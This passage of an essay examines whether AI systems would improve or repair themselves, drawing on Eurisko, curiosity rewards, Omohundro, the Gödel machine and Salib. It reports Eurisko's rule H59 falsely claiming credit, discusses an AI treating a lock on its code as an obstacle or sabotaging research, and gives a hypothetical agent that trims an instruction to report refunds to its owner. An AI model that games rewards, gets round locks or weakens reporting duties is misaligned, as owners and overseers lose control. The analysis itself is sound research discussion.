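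Eurisko could also catch slow rules. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a more careful test of whether it was. Lenat says the program's timing records showed many times that a rule written by other rules took longer on its quick test than on its careful one.

Eurisko did worse when it edited ordinary code. It ran in Lisp, which has two tests for equality. EQ checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko tried running EQ first inside EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise this made EQUAL faster, which exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp. But when Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, most of the replacements were bugs and only a few were improvements. Its edits to its loop-control code always produced bugs. Lenat thought that large programs were too finely balanced for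 random changes. Eurisko did better with short pieces of code whose purpose and format it had on record.

Eurisko's drive was therefore partly aimed at its own defects, at least where Lenat had supplied a standard such as running time, but most of its effort went elsewhere. In mathematics, it spent about half its time usefully rediscovering AM's results, a quarter generating awful concepts, and a quarter trying to invent new heuristics and new kinds of property for its records.

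### The rule that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it did so well, so he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. If 20 rules each made one good discovery in a night, and each credit added five points, each rule would gain five points and H59 would gain 100 without discovering anything.

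Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, so they could have changed any check on claims of credit. Lenat eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Exo's protected core follows the same principle more than 40 years later.

Another rule classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first Eurisko eliminated. Unlike H59, which is a case of reward hacking, this rule seems to have been a mistaken diagnosis of the program's problems.

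### Why Eurisko stopped

In 1983, Lenat explained that early versions of Eurisko stored each heuristic as long blocks of code, and altering them nearly always produced nonsense. When he split the rules into many short labelled parts, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to three, the alterations began to make sense. He then expected the program to keep improving.

Four years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued instead, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, that Eurisko knew too little to begin with. They thought that it probably had enough methods and that computing time had not been the limit. A program with little knowledge has trouble telling which of its new ideas are useful, so it learns slowly. They compared it to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. In practice, according to an article on LessWrong, people had to enter many new concepts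 and rules for every subject. Traveller alone needed 146 concepts. Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand.

Neither explanation includes a lack of motivation. This is evidence against the third premise, although Lenat was judging his own program and reports no experiment isolating the cause. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made the same complaint about AM, calling it a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Lenat's morning reviews add to the uncertainty, since nobody knows how long Eurisko's agenda would have stayed productive without them.

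### Curiosity as learning progress

In Eurisko, many hand-written rules decided what was interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, reduced interest to a single quantity. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he proposed rewarding a system for getting better at predicting or compressing what it has observed. In simplified notation, the reward is

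*r* = *C*(*p*₀, *h*) − *C*(*p*₁, *h*).

Here *h* is everything the system has observed so far, *p*₀ is its model of the world before a round of learning, and *p*₁ is its model afterwards. *C* measures how poorly a given model describes *h*, using a quantity such as the total prediction error or the number of bits needed to store *h*. A system that predicts well also compresses well, because it needs to store only its mistakes. The formula compares the two models on the same *h*, so a stretch of easy new data doesn't count as progress.

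Suppose a program is rewarded for reducing its average error and can spend an hour on either of two activities. In the first, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so it earns a reward of 0.10. In the second, it watches pure noise and its error stays at 0.50, so the reward is 0. If the reward were the error itself, the program would always prefer the noise. Burda and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They rewarded agents for prediction error and put a television with randomly changing pictures in a virtual maze. The television slowed the agents' exploration considerably.

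Rewarding learning progress produces something like boredom. If another hour of an activity reduces the error only from 0.30 to 0.28, the reward drops to 0.02, and a different activity may offer more. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) built a drive of this kind into a small robot dog on a play mat. Without being given a list of exercises, the robot started with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

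A difficult subject may show no progress for the first ten hours, and a curious program could give up after one. Lenat similarly warned that a researcher, human or machine, who leaves a topic as soon as progress levels off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Eurisko had a separate agenda for each topic partly for this reason.

### Interesting faults and important ones

Curiosity might seem a good motive for a program to study itself, but it doesn't reliably lead to the faults that matter. Consider a program that runs a web shop and tries to predict its own behaviour. It has three faults to study:

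| Fault | Prediction error before and after an hour's study | Curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pages load slightly late, in an odd weekly pattern | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Every refund over €500 goes out twice | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0 |
| A failing disk corrupts orders at random | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |

A program rewarded for improving its predictions would study the slow pages on a shop's website and ignore double refunds and corrupted orders. It already predicts the refunds perfectly, and the corrupted orders look random to it, so neither earns a reward. Multiplying each reward by the cost of the fault wouldn't help, because zero times any cost is still zero. The reward would need a separate term for cost, and someone would have to specify what each fault costs.

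Even for the slow pages, the program is rewarded for understanding the fault. Once it can predict exactly when the pages will be late, the reward stops, whether or not it has fixed anything. A reward for learning progress leads the program to model its own behaviour more accurately. Curiosity can help it find where that behaviour falls short of a standard, because a surprising result is often a wrong one, but curiosity has no particular tendency to correct the behaviour.

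### Set points

Hunger works differently from curiosity, because it depends on how far the body is from where it should be. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each internal quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. The animal's drive *D* is its distance from all its set points together, and its reward is the reduction in that distance:

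*D* = √(Σ(*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*)²), *r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after),

where *hᵢ* is the current level of one quantity and *hᵢ*\* is its set point. This is the simplest case of their formula, which allows other exponents.

For a program, the quantities could be its error rate, response time and memory use. To measure them on a common scale, suppose that one unit of each is the amount its designers regard as a nuisance. Suppose also that the error rate is three units above its set point, the response time is four above, and memory use is at its set point. The distance is then √(9 + 16) = 5. Fixing the slowness would reduce it to 3, for a reward of 2, while fixing the errors would reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1. The program should therefore fix the slowness first.

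The designers' choice of units determines this. If they had considered errors twice as serious, the errors would measure six units and the distance would be about 7.2. Fixing the errors would then earn about 3.2, and fixing the slowness only about 1.2. The designers would also have to make some of the set points one-sided, because the formula as written penalises a program for responding too fast.

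A reward for each repair would pay a program to break things and mend them. The homeostatic reward doesn't. If a program lets its distance rise from 3 to 5 and then brings it back, it loses 2 and gains 2. Keramati and Gutkin also assume that later rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* below 1 for each step. The total reward then works out as

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The starting distance *D*₀ is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to keep the later distances small. The best policy therefore keeps the system close to its set points, which may mean acting before it drifts from them. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after a signal learn to raise their body temperature at the signal, before the drug can lower it. A program could similarly learn to start extra servers before the Monday rush.

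This drive responds to the program's own condition, but only to the parts that somebody measures. The patched `mean` function, which returned 0 where it used to raise an error, would lower the error rate and earn a reward. The double refunds would not affect error rate, response time or memory. Once every measurement is at its set point, the drive does not prompt the program to look for anything else.

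One could add a gauge that drifts by itself, as blood sugar does, such as the number of days since the program last tested each part of its code. This number would grow until the program ran some tests, giving it a recurring drive to check its code. That might be quite useful, although the tests would still need an oracle to identify which results were wrong.

### Effective, efficient and curious

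In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) hoped to derive several drives from a single drive to make better use of limited resources. Every real machine has limited time, energy and input, so it must account for the resources it uses in thinking as well as in acting. A machine with this drive will try to reach its goals more reliably and with fewer resources. It will also use spare time to learn, since what it learns now can save resources later. In their framework, the machine works when it has outside goals and plays when it has none. It also "dreams", which means reorganising what it knows without acting on the world.

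Curiosity can save a machine time. Suppose it spends ten seconds planning a task that comes up often, and an hour of experimenting would cut this to four seconds. If the machine has to take that hour from other work, it recovers the time after 600 repetitions. If it would otherwise have been idle, it saves time from the first repetition.

Muehlhauser, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview for a research institute, summarises the paper as showing how such agents "will naturally strive" for these things. This overstates the conclusion. The argument has to assume a drive to use resources better, because scarcity alone doesn't create one. A pocket calculator has very little memory and does nothing to conserve it. Limited resources can explain why a machine with a goal would benefit from being efficient and curious, but someone still has to build it to act that way.

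The same interview covers Sleight, a system that Steunebrink built for experiments with programs that inspect themselves. Sleight divides its work into such small steps that a program has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. Steunebrink contrasts it with a machine that may adjust itself only at two o'clock each morning and so cannot control when it looks. Sleight solves this technical problem, but the ability to inspect itself doesn't give a program a motive for choosing one of those chances over another.

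AERA, the architecture that Steunebrink and colleagues used as their example, stores its knowledge as many small models, each predicting what follows from what. When predictions fail, AERA lowers its rating of the models that made them and searches for better ones. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues reported that a version of AERA learned to take either role in a simple interview by watching people conduct one.

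Steunebrink (2017), in a talk also called *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, named AERA as an existing example of how machines should change themselves. Each change should be small and should add to the system instead of overwriting part of it. The system should treat the change as tentative, rate it over time, and be able to undo it. It doesn't need to prove beforehand that a change will help, because it can learn from experience whether it did. This approach resembles Eurisko's worth numbers, but makes mistakes easier to undo.

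Steunebrink also wants a system to keep its knowledge separate from its goals. AERA's drive therefore targets the system's false beliefs about what will happen, as well as waste, which a program can measure by itself with a clock. But if a goal is wrong, better predictions only help the system reach it sooner. Steunebrink leaves that problem largely to the people who teach the machine, and says they bear more responsibility than those who build it.

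### Language models that set their own tasks

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a learning program needed a large stock of general knowledge before it could make much progress. Language models now start with such a stock, and researchers have begun to let them decide what to practise. Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. The model proposed each task based on what it had and could already do, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Voyager found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds. When the researchers replaced its chosen tasks with a random sequence, it found 93% fewer. The choice of task evidently matters a great deal, but Voyager's tasks were all about new skills.

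*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on tasks that it wrote for itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to get the output. The same model then sees two of these three parts and has to supply the third. It might predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Software checks each answer by running the code. The reward for proposing a task is

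*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and otherwise *r* = 0,

where *s* is the model's average success rate at solving it. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts, the task earns 0.75. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing.

This reward resembles Schmidhuber's curiosity, but it measures difficulty rather than progress. Guesses at three coin tosses are right one time in eight, so a task that asked for them would earn 0.875 forever without teaching anything. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by allowing only programs that give the same output every time.

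Training without any tasks written by people raised the average score of a coding model with seven billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. On mathematics tests, the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Some of the gain may come from better use of knowledge the model already had. Even so, the drive worked without anyone choosing the exercises. It directed the model toward puzzles at the edge of its ability, and in that sense toward its weaknesses, but users don't necessarily need solutions to the puzzles that the model often fails.

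The oracle problem returns with tasks that software can't check. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to set mathematics questions and another to answer them. The question-setter was rewarded most when the other copy's answers agreed about half the time, and the most common answer counted as correct. Scores improved at first. But the reward kept favouring harder questions even as they made the most common answer an unreliable standard. The share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% by the third round.

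*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei et al., 2025) extends self-play to bug repair. A single model alternates between planting bugs in real software projects and repairing them. When it plants a bug, it must also supply tests that pass on the original code and fail on the buggy version. It then weakens the project's existing tests so that they miss the bug. The model receives the highest reward for planting bugs that it can repair only occasionally. The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it did better than one trained on issues and tests written by people.

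This drive is about defects, but only ones that the model itself put into other people's programs, so their locations are already known. The training treats the code before the change as correct. If that code already contained the double-refund fault, a "repair" would have to preserve it. The method can therefore make a model much better at fixing faults without helping it identify faults in its own behaviour.

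Two agents from 2026, ELITE and Ouroboros, come closer to the kind of drive that is missing according to the third premise, because both work on faults in their own harnesses. Their designers gave them a reason to work on themselves through instructions in ordinary language, a much simpler method than Eurisko's agendas or Schmidhuber's formula. These instructions still give a program an objective that includes its own condition.

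On that reading the third premise is false, and arguably has been since Eurisko, but a weaker version of it holds. Every drive here depends on a measure of worth, prediction error, distance from a set point or success on a task, and none of these measures would have picked out the double refunds. Someone could tell ELITE or Ouroboros to look for faults that cost users money, and a capable model might well find this one by reading the code, using the knowledge that shops don't mean to pay refunds twice. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought Eurisko lacked this kind of knowledge.

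## Whether any goal gives a reason for self-improvement

ELITE and Ouroboros work on their own faults because people told them to. A more capable system might not need to be told. If it has any goal, and a fault in its code makes that goal harder to reach, it already has a reason to fix the fault. This reason is instrumental, because the repair matters only as a means to the goal. If the argument is right, designers don't have to supply a separate motive for self-repair, and the third premise is false for any sufficiently capable system with a goal.

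### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have several "drives", including drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. This meaning is looser than the one in the previous section, where designers had to build the drives.

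Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute summary, used a chess-playing robot as his example. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to win it chess games.
2. One thing it could do is change its own software or hardware.
3. A better algorithm would help it in every later game as well as in the next one.
4. Improving itself is therefore often among the best actions it could take.

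These steps don't depend on chess, so the same reasoning should hold for a robot that delivers parcels. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro adds that a chess robot with access to its source code would have reason to study computer science and compiler design.

### What the argument needs

The argument applies only to a system that can act on its own code, which excludes an ordinary chess program that can only choose moves. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) also requires the system to have a precise model of its current design and of its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by desirability. Language models have no such model of their own weights, though an agent can read its harness much as it reads any other code.

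The system also has to predict a change's effects some way into the future. Omohundro warns that an edit that subtly altered the system's goals would spoil everything it did afterwards, judged by its present standards. He concludes that such systems would study themselves closely before changing anything.

Omohundro doubts that locking a powerful system out of its own code would stop it from improving itself, because it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If it couldn't edit its code, it might build a second program to do the improved computation. The lock may well be enough to stop a weaker system, since getting around it takes ability and effort.

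Finally, the gain has to exceed the cost. Suppose an agent processes invoices, and a clumsy tool wastes some time on each one. Repairing the tool pays if

*p* × *g* × *n* > *c* + *q* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the repair works, *g* is the time it saves per invoice, *n* is the number of invoices left, *c* is the time the repair takes, *q* is the chance that it breaks something else, and *L* is the time lost if it does. Say the repair takes an hour, has a 90% chance of saving ten seconds per invoice, and has a 5% chance of doing damage that costs 20,000 seconds. The right-hand side is then 3,600 + 1,000 = 4,600 seconds. With 1,000 invoices left, the expected saving is 9,000 seconds and the agent should make the repair. With 300 left, it is 2,700 and the agent should put up with the clumsy tool.

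So the same fault can be worth fixing for one agent and not for another, depending on how far its goal extends. A current agent's goal is often a single task for a single user, which gives it little instrumental reason to fix something that will only slow down the next user's task. The results from Exo fit this pattern, since its early effort on new tools was useful for repetitive work and wasted on varied quests.

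Bostrom generalised Omohundro's idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and getting better at reasoning, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. But he noted several exceptions for self-improvement. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and by the same reasoning an agent whose developers fix bugs promptly may have little reason to fix them itself. An agent may also do better with less ability if greater ability takes a lot of resources to maintain. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

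Bostrom also disagrees with Omohundro about repairs that bring little benefit. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove every irrationality it had the resources to remove, including ones that nobody was yet exploiting. One example is preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, which could keep a traveller driving in circles. Bostrom replies that an agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. An agent therefore has an instrumental reason to fix only the faults it expects to get in its way, which may be a small part of what a programmer would call defects.

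Bostrom strengthens the argument in one respect by pointing out that even a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, can justify endless checking. After making the paperclips, an agent could use spare resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but still worth doing if the agent has no better use for the resources. A program with a goal and idle time might test itself for similar reasons.

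### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) formalized the argument. His machine starts with one program that deals with the outside world, perhaps rather badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, the resources each operation uses, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal.

The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The machine runs the rewriting program only once it has proved that

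*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit* = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)].

- *u* is the utility function. In the usual case it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, with the costs of its own computing taken into account.
- *t*₁ is a moment slightly in the future, because checking the proof and switching over take time.
- *s*(*t*₁) is the machine's internal state at that moment, including its code, and *Env*(*t*₁) is the state of its surroundings.
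- *switchbit* is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, the rewriting program takes over, and if it is 0, the present code carries on.
- ⊕ means "the same state, except that this bit has the value shown".

The left-hand side is the value of switching now, and the right-hand side is the value of not switching. Since the present code includes the proof searcher, not switching means continuing to look for something better. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected total reward from 100 to 110 but would also erase the proof searcher. If the searcher would probably soon find another rewrite, so that waiting is worth 128, the inequality is false and the machine waits. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

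The utility function needs no term for self-repair. A machine rewarded only for delivering parcels would fix a slow subroutine as soon as it could prove that the fix led to more deliveries. In this sense the Gödel machine supports Omohundro's argument. But its designers had to install a proof searcher that looks for useful rewrites from the start. The goal also does not always favour improvement. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy is to press the same rewarding lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

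### Why nobody has built one

No full implementation of the Gödel machine exists, and the difficulty of getting its axioms right may be part of the reason. The axioms would be easy to write for the leap-year program, since the calendar rule is known and a short proof would show that the corrected rule always agrees with it. For the weather page, they would have to describe how users respond to a blank page and to a false zero, and a proof from wrong axioms could justify a harmful rewrite.

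A second reason is that some improvements cannot be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if a program can list the axioms and they are rich enough for arithmetic. The machine must ignore an improvement if the statement that it is useful is one of these. Schmidhuber accepts this but says that people couldn't do much in such cases either. He also acknowledges a more practical limit, which is that a real machine cannot use a proof it has no time to find.

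The search could take an enormous amount of time. In its simplest version, his machine tries out short programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to their probability. With *K* possible instructions, a program of *l* instructions has probability *K*⁻*ˡ*. If there are ten instructions and the program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, that program gets one step in every 10²⁰. On a computer that takes a billion steps a second, it would run one step roughly every 3,200 years. A better initial guess about which programs to try would shorten the search, but someone would have to supply it.

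Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. It might be simple to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the brief time it takes, without calculating the overall value of making the change or not making it. In another example, an agent with an empty fridge realises at 8 p.m. that the shops close at 8.30, and it can show that it should leave now without working out the best route. Repairing one known bug is more like these cases than like redesigning a whole system.

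### Trusting a successor

Suppose a machine could find proofs quickly. It would still have trouble with one kind of rewrite, the kind that produces a successor able to make further rewrites. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2013, explains the difficulty with a toy AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be good. The AI is considering whether to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It would like to reason as follows:

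1. The new version will take an action only if it has proved that the outcome will be good.
2. If it has proved this, the outcome will in fact be good.
3. So whatever the new version does, the outcome will be good.

The first step follows from the new version's code. The second is the claim that everything provable in the AI's own system of logic is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove this about itself, even though the AI already relies on the same kind of proof for its own decisions.

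More exactly, by the theorem, such a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" only when it can already prove *S*. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove the false statement 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. For the toy AI, *S* might be "the new version's 500th action will have a good outcome". The AI can't prove this in advance, because it doesn't know what that action will be. If it had to work out every later action first, it would gain little from a faster successor.

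This suggests that some of the most valuable rewrites may lack proofs, namely those that hand future decisions to a successor that reasons in the same way. It is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which is about rewrites that already have a proof.

Fallenstein does not expect real AI systems to prove that their actions will turn out well, since they will be uncertain about most things. But similar paradoxes of self-reference affect simple forms of reasoning with probabilities, so the problem may remain. Small risks also add up over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance of at least one corruption in a billion rewrites is about 63%. Keeping that chance near 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per rewrite. Fallenstein thinks only machine-checked formal proof could give that much confidence about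 situations too different from the present to test.

The requirement is much weaker for mistakes a system can recover from. Fallenstein would allow a system to rely on experience when choosing, say, an image-processing algorithm, though probably not when changing the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the same goals. On this view, the Löbian obstacle needn't keep a program from fixing its leap-year rule, as long as someone can restore the old rule.

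### Salib's case against self-improvement

Omohundro saw the danger that a rewrite might alter a system's goals, and inferred that the system would be careful. Salib infers that it would usually be better off not improving itself at all. He writes that AIs would "fear" improved versions of themselves, using the word as a metaphor for how a goal-seeking system would act.

He argues that people's three main reasons for worrying about a highly capable AI apply equally to an AI thinking about building a more capable one. The new AI's goals may differ from its builder's, almost any goal gives it reasons to acquire power, and nobody knows how to ensure that its goals match its builder's, which is the alignment problem.

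Salib gives two reasons why an AI may not gain an advantage here by copying its own objective into the new version. First, if an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, then a copy with the same objective gets credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for metal. Second, training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues the objective used to train it. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

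A system that improves itself by training a successor may fail to pass on its own goal. For example, a system that people reward for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trains a better successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor is an improvement by the original reward, but by the first system's values it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first system can't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody, including the system itself, can yet interpret.

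### Three abilities in six orders

Whether an AI would actually hold back depends, according to Salib, on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a differently motivated successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. There are six orders in which these could appear:

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
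| 2. Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| 3. Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| 4. Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has solved both problems | Low |
| 5. Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| 6. Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

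Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to appear first. Seeing the risk only requires an AI to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also requires the ability to do advanced research. He expects alignment last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

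He adds that if the fourth, fifth or sixth order turned out to be likely, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI, and people would probably solve it soon. So those orders are less alarming than they look in the table.

One weak point in the ranking is the step from understanding a risk to acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could readily explain the argument, including how it applies to AIs that build other AIs. But a model can explain an argument when asked and still ignore it when choosing what to do, just as Tsui's models could correct errors that they usually left alone. Coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses may already fit the first order, in which improvement comes before any recognition of risk. Salib accepts that this order would be likely if AIs improved themselves by accident or in the course of other work.

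Another difficulty is that people may replace an AI even if it declines to improve itself. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. An AI that expects this to happen soon has less to lose from building a successor of its own, and might prefer one that it had at least tried to align. Salib answers that AIs might act together to stop people from building dangerous successors, for instance by sabotaging research. This requires much more of them than declining to improve themselves.

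### Gans's model

An economist reached a similar conclusion several years earlier. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, began with a "jungle" economy, in which there is no trade and anyone can take everything that belongs to someone weaker. People have strengths *s* from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) is the amount of resources held by people of strength *s*. An AI that wants only to make paperclips starts with no strength. It can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), and it then has

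(everything held by people weaker than *y*) − *c*(*y*)

to turn into paperclips. It keeps getting stronger as long as each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs.

Suppose that people hold one unit of resources in total, spread evenly over the range of strengths. If *c*(*y*) = *y*²/4, each increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, so the AI increases its strength to *y* = 1, takes everything, and has 0.75 left after subtracting *c*(*y*). If *c*(*y*) = *y*², further increases use more resources than they gain once *y* passes 0.5, so the AI stops after taking half.

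Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI now faces a control problem, which Gans defines as a situation where the specialist has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator could defend, and becomes stronger than its creator. A specialist in gaining power would use all its resources to gain more power and return nothing for making paperclips. Gans concludes that an AI with any other goal will never switch on such a specialist.

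Salib, who reaches much the same result, calls these assumptions contestable and adds a third, that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem. The first assumption is false for self-repair, since ELITE edits its own code without creating a specialist that has goals of its own. Gans's conclusion is also only about power. It gives an AI no reason to avoid finding a better way to make paperclips, or to leave a bug in the program that counts them.

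### Small repairs and new models

Salib's argument is strongest for the training of new weights, as he says himself. Training is what might replace a taste for bending with a taste for casting. He also considers an AI that only moves to faster hardware, and calls this a fairly limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. He adds that a mind running at very high speed might still develop new priorities. A harness repair is usually smaller than either, though some harness edits come close to changing a goal:

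| Change | Could it alter what the system pursues? | How far Salib's argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a tool that misreads dates | Hardly | Barely |
| Running the same model faster | Possibly, at extreme speeds | Weakly |
| Making exact copies of the system | The goals match, but may set the copies against each other | Partly |
| Rewriting the standing instructions | Yes, because they partly set the goal | Partly |
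| Retraining the weights or training a new model | Yes | Fully |

Fixing the date tool doesn't create a rival to the agent or change its weights, and the agent can read, test and undo the edit. If the tool makes the agent late with its work, Omohundro's reason applies and Salib's objection has little force. But editing the agent's standing instructions, even by a few words, can change what it is trying to do. For example, an agent told to report doubtful refunds to the shop's owner might shorten this to "resolve doubtful refunds" because the reports take time.

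Salib also excludes narrow systems that lack a basic model of their own goals, because he is replying to an argument about rational agents. Many present-day repair programs fall into this group. Janus Manager, for example, could have neither a reason to avoid an improved version of itself nor an instrumental reason to want one. The objection therefore does not apply to most self-repair, but it gives some support to the view that a capable system would stop short of rebuilding its own mind.

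### Flaws by the system's own standard

A system that improves itself for instrumental reasons judges improvements by its existing goal. This is the main point of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It page on whether AIs will correct their own flaws. They think AIs that can improve themselves probably will, but that each will fix "what it sees as flaws". They compare this to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and therefore more dangerous rather than kinder. An AI with something like curiosity might treat that curiosity as a flaw and replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

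The web shop that sends out every large refund twice is a milder case. An agent whose goal is to protect the shop's profits has a strong instrumental reason to find and fix the fault. An agent whose goal is to close refund requests quickly has none, because the second payment doesn't delay anything. It might even remove a slow check that would have caught the error. Both agents would be improving themselves by their own standards, but the second would be getting worse by the owner's, and greater capability would make it more skilled at removing the check.

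This weakens the reply to the third premise. Omohundro's argument can explain why a system would improve itself without a separate drive to do so, but the system's repairs will match what people want only as far as its goal does. Somebody has to supply that goal, and doing so takes much the same knowledge as writing good tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AIs can't yet remake themselves at will, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They guess that current AIs don't quite have a preference to be different. In the summer of 2025 they asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it mentioned remembering earlier conversations and understanding emotion better. They give the answer little weight, since language models will also claim to be hungry.

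### What models do with the means to change themselves

Watching what models do is more informative than asking them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. Software repeated this cycle, normally up to 20 times.

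Each run gave the model one of three instructions. The first was to create a better version of itself, and the second was to create a happier one. The third, "freedom mode", assigned no goal and let the model use the tools however it liked or stop at once. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, for a total of 54.

The models changed themselves even without a goal. Over the 18 runs in freedom mode, they adopted or drafted 134 prompts of their own, about seven per run. When they stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all of their runs. Opus usually did so within three rounds, saying that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended another of its runs, in which it had instructions to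 improve, and it was still adding material after 101 rounds. Grok-4 tended to stop when it had no goal or was pursuing happiness, but not when it was told to improve.

This is only partly a test of unprompted self-improvement. The software supplied the tools and kept calling the model, and an empty prompt with a set of editing tools is a fairly strong hint to make changes. The models were also editing text, and nothing was broken. Still, the differences between models are hard to explain by instrumental reasons alone, which should have been much the same for all six. Training probably explains more of them. GPT-4o's long run also shows that a model can keep modifying itself long after there are no faults left to fix.

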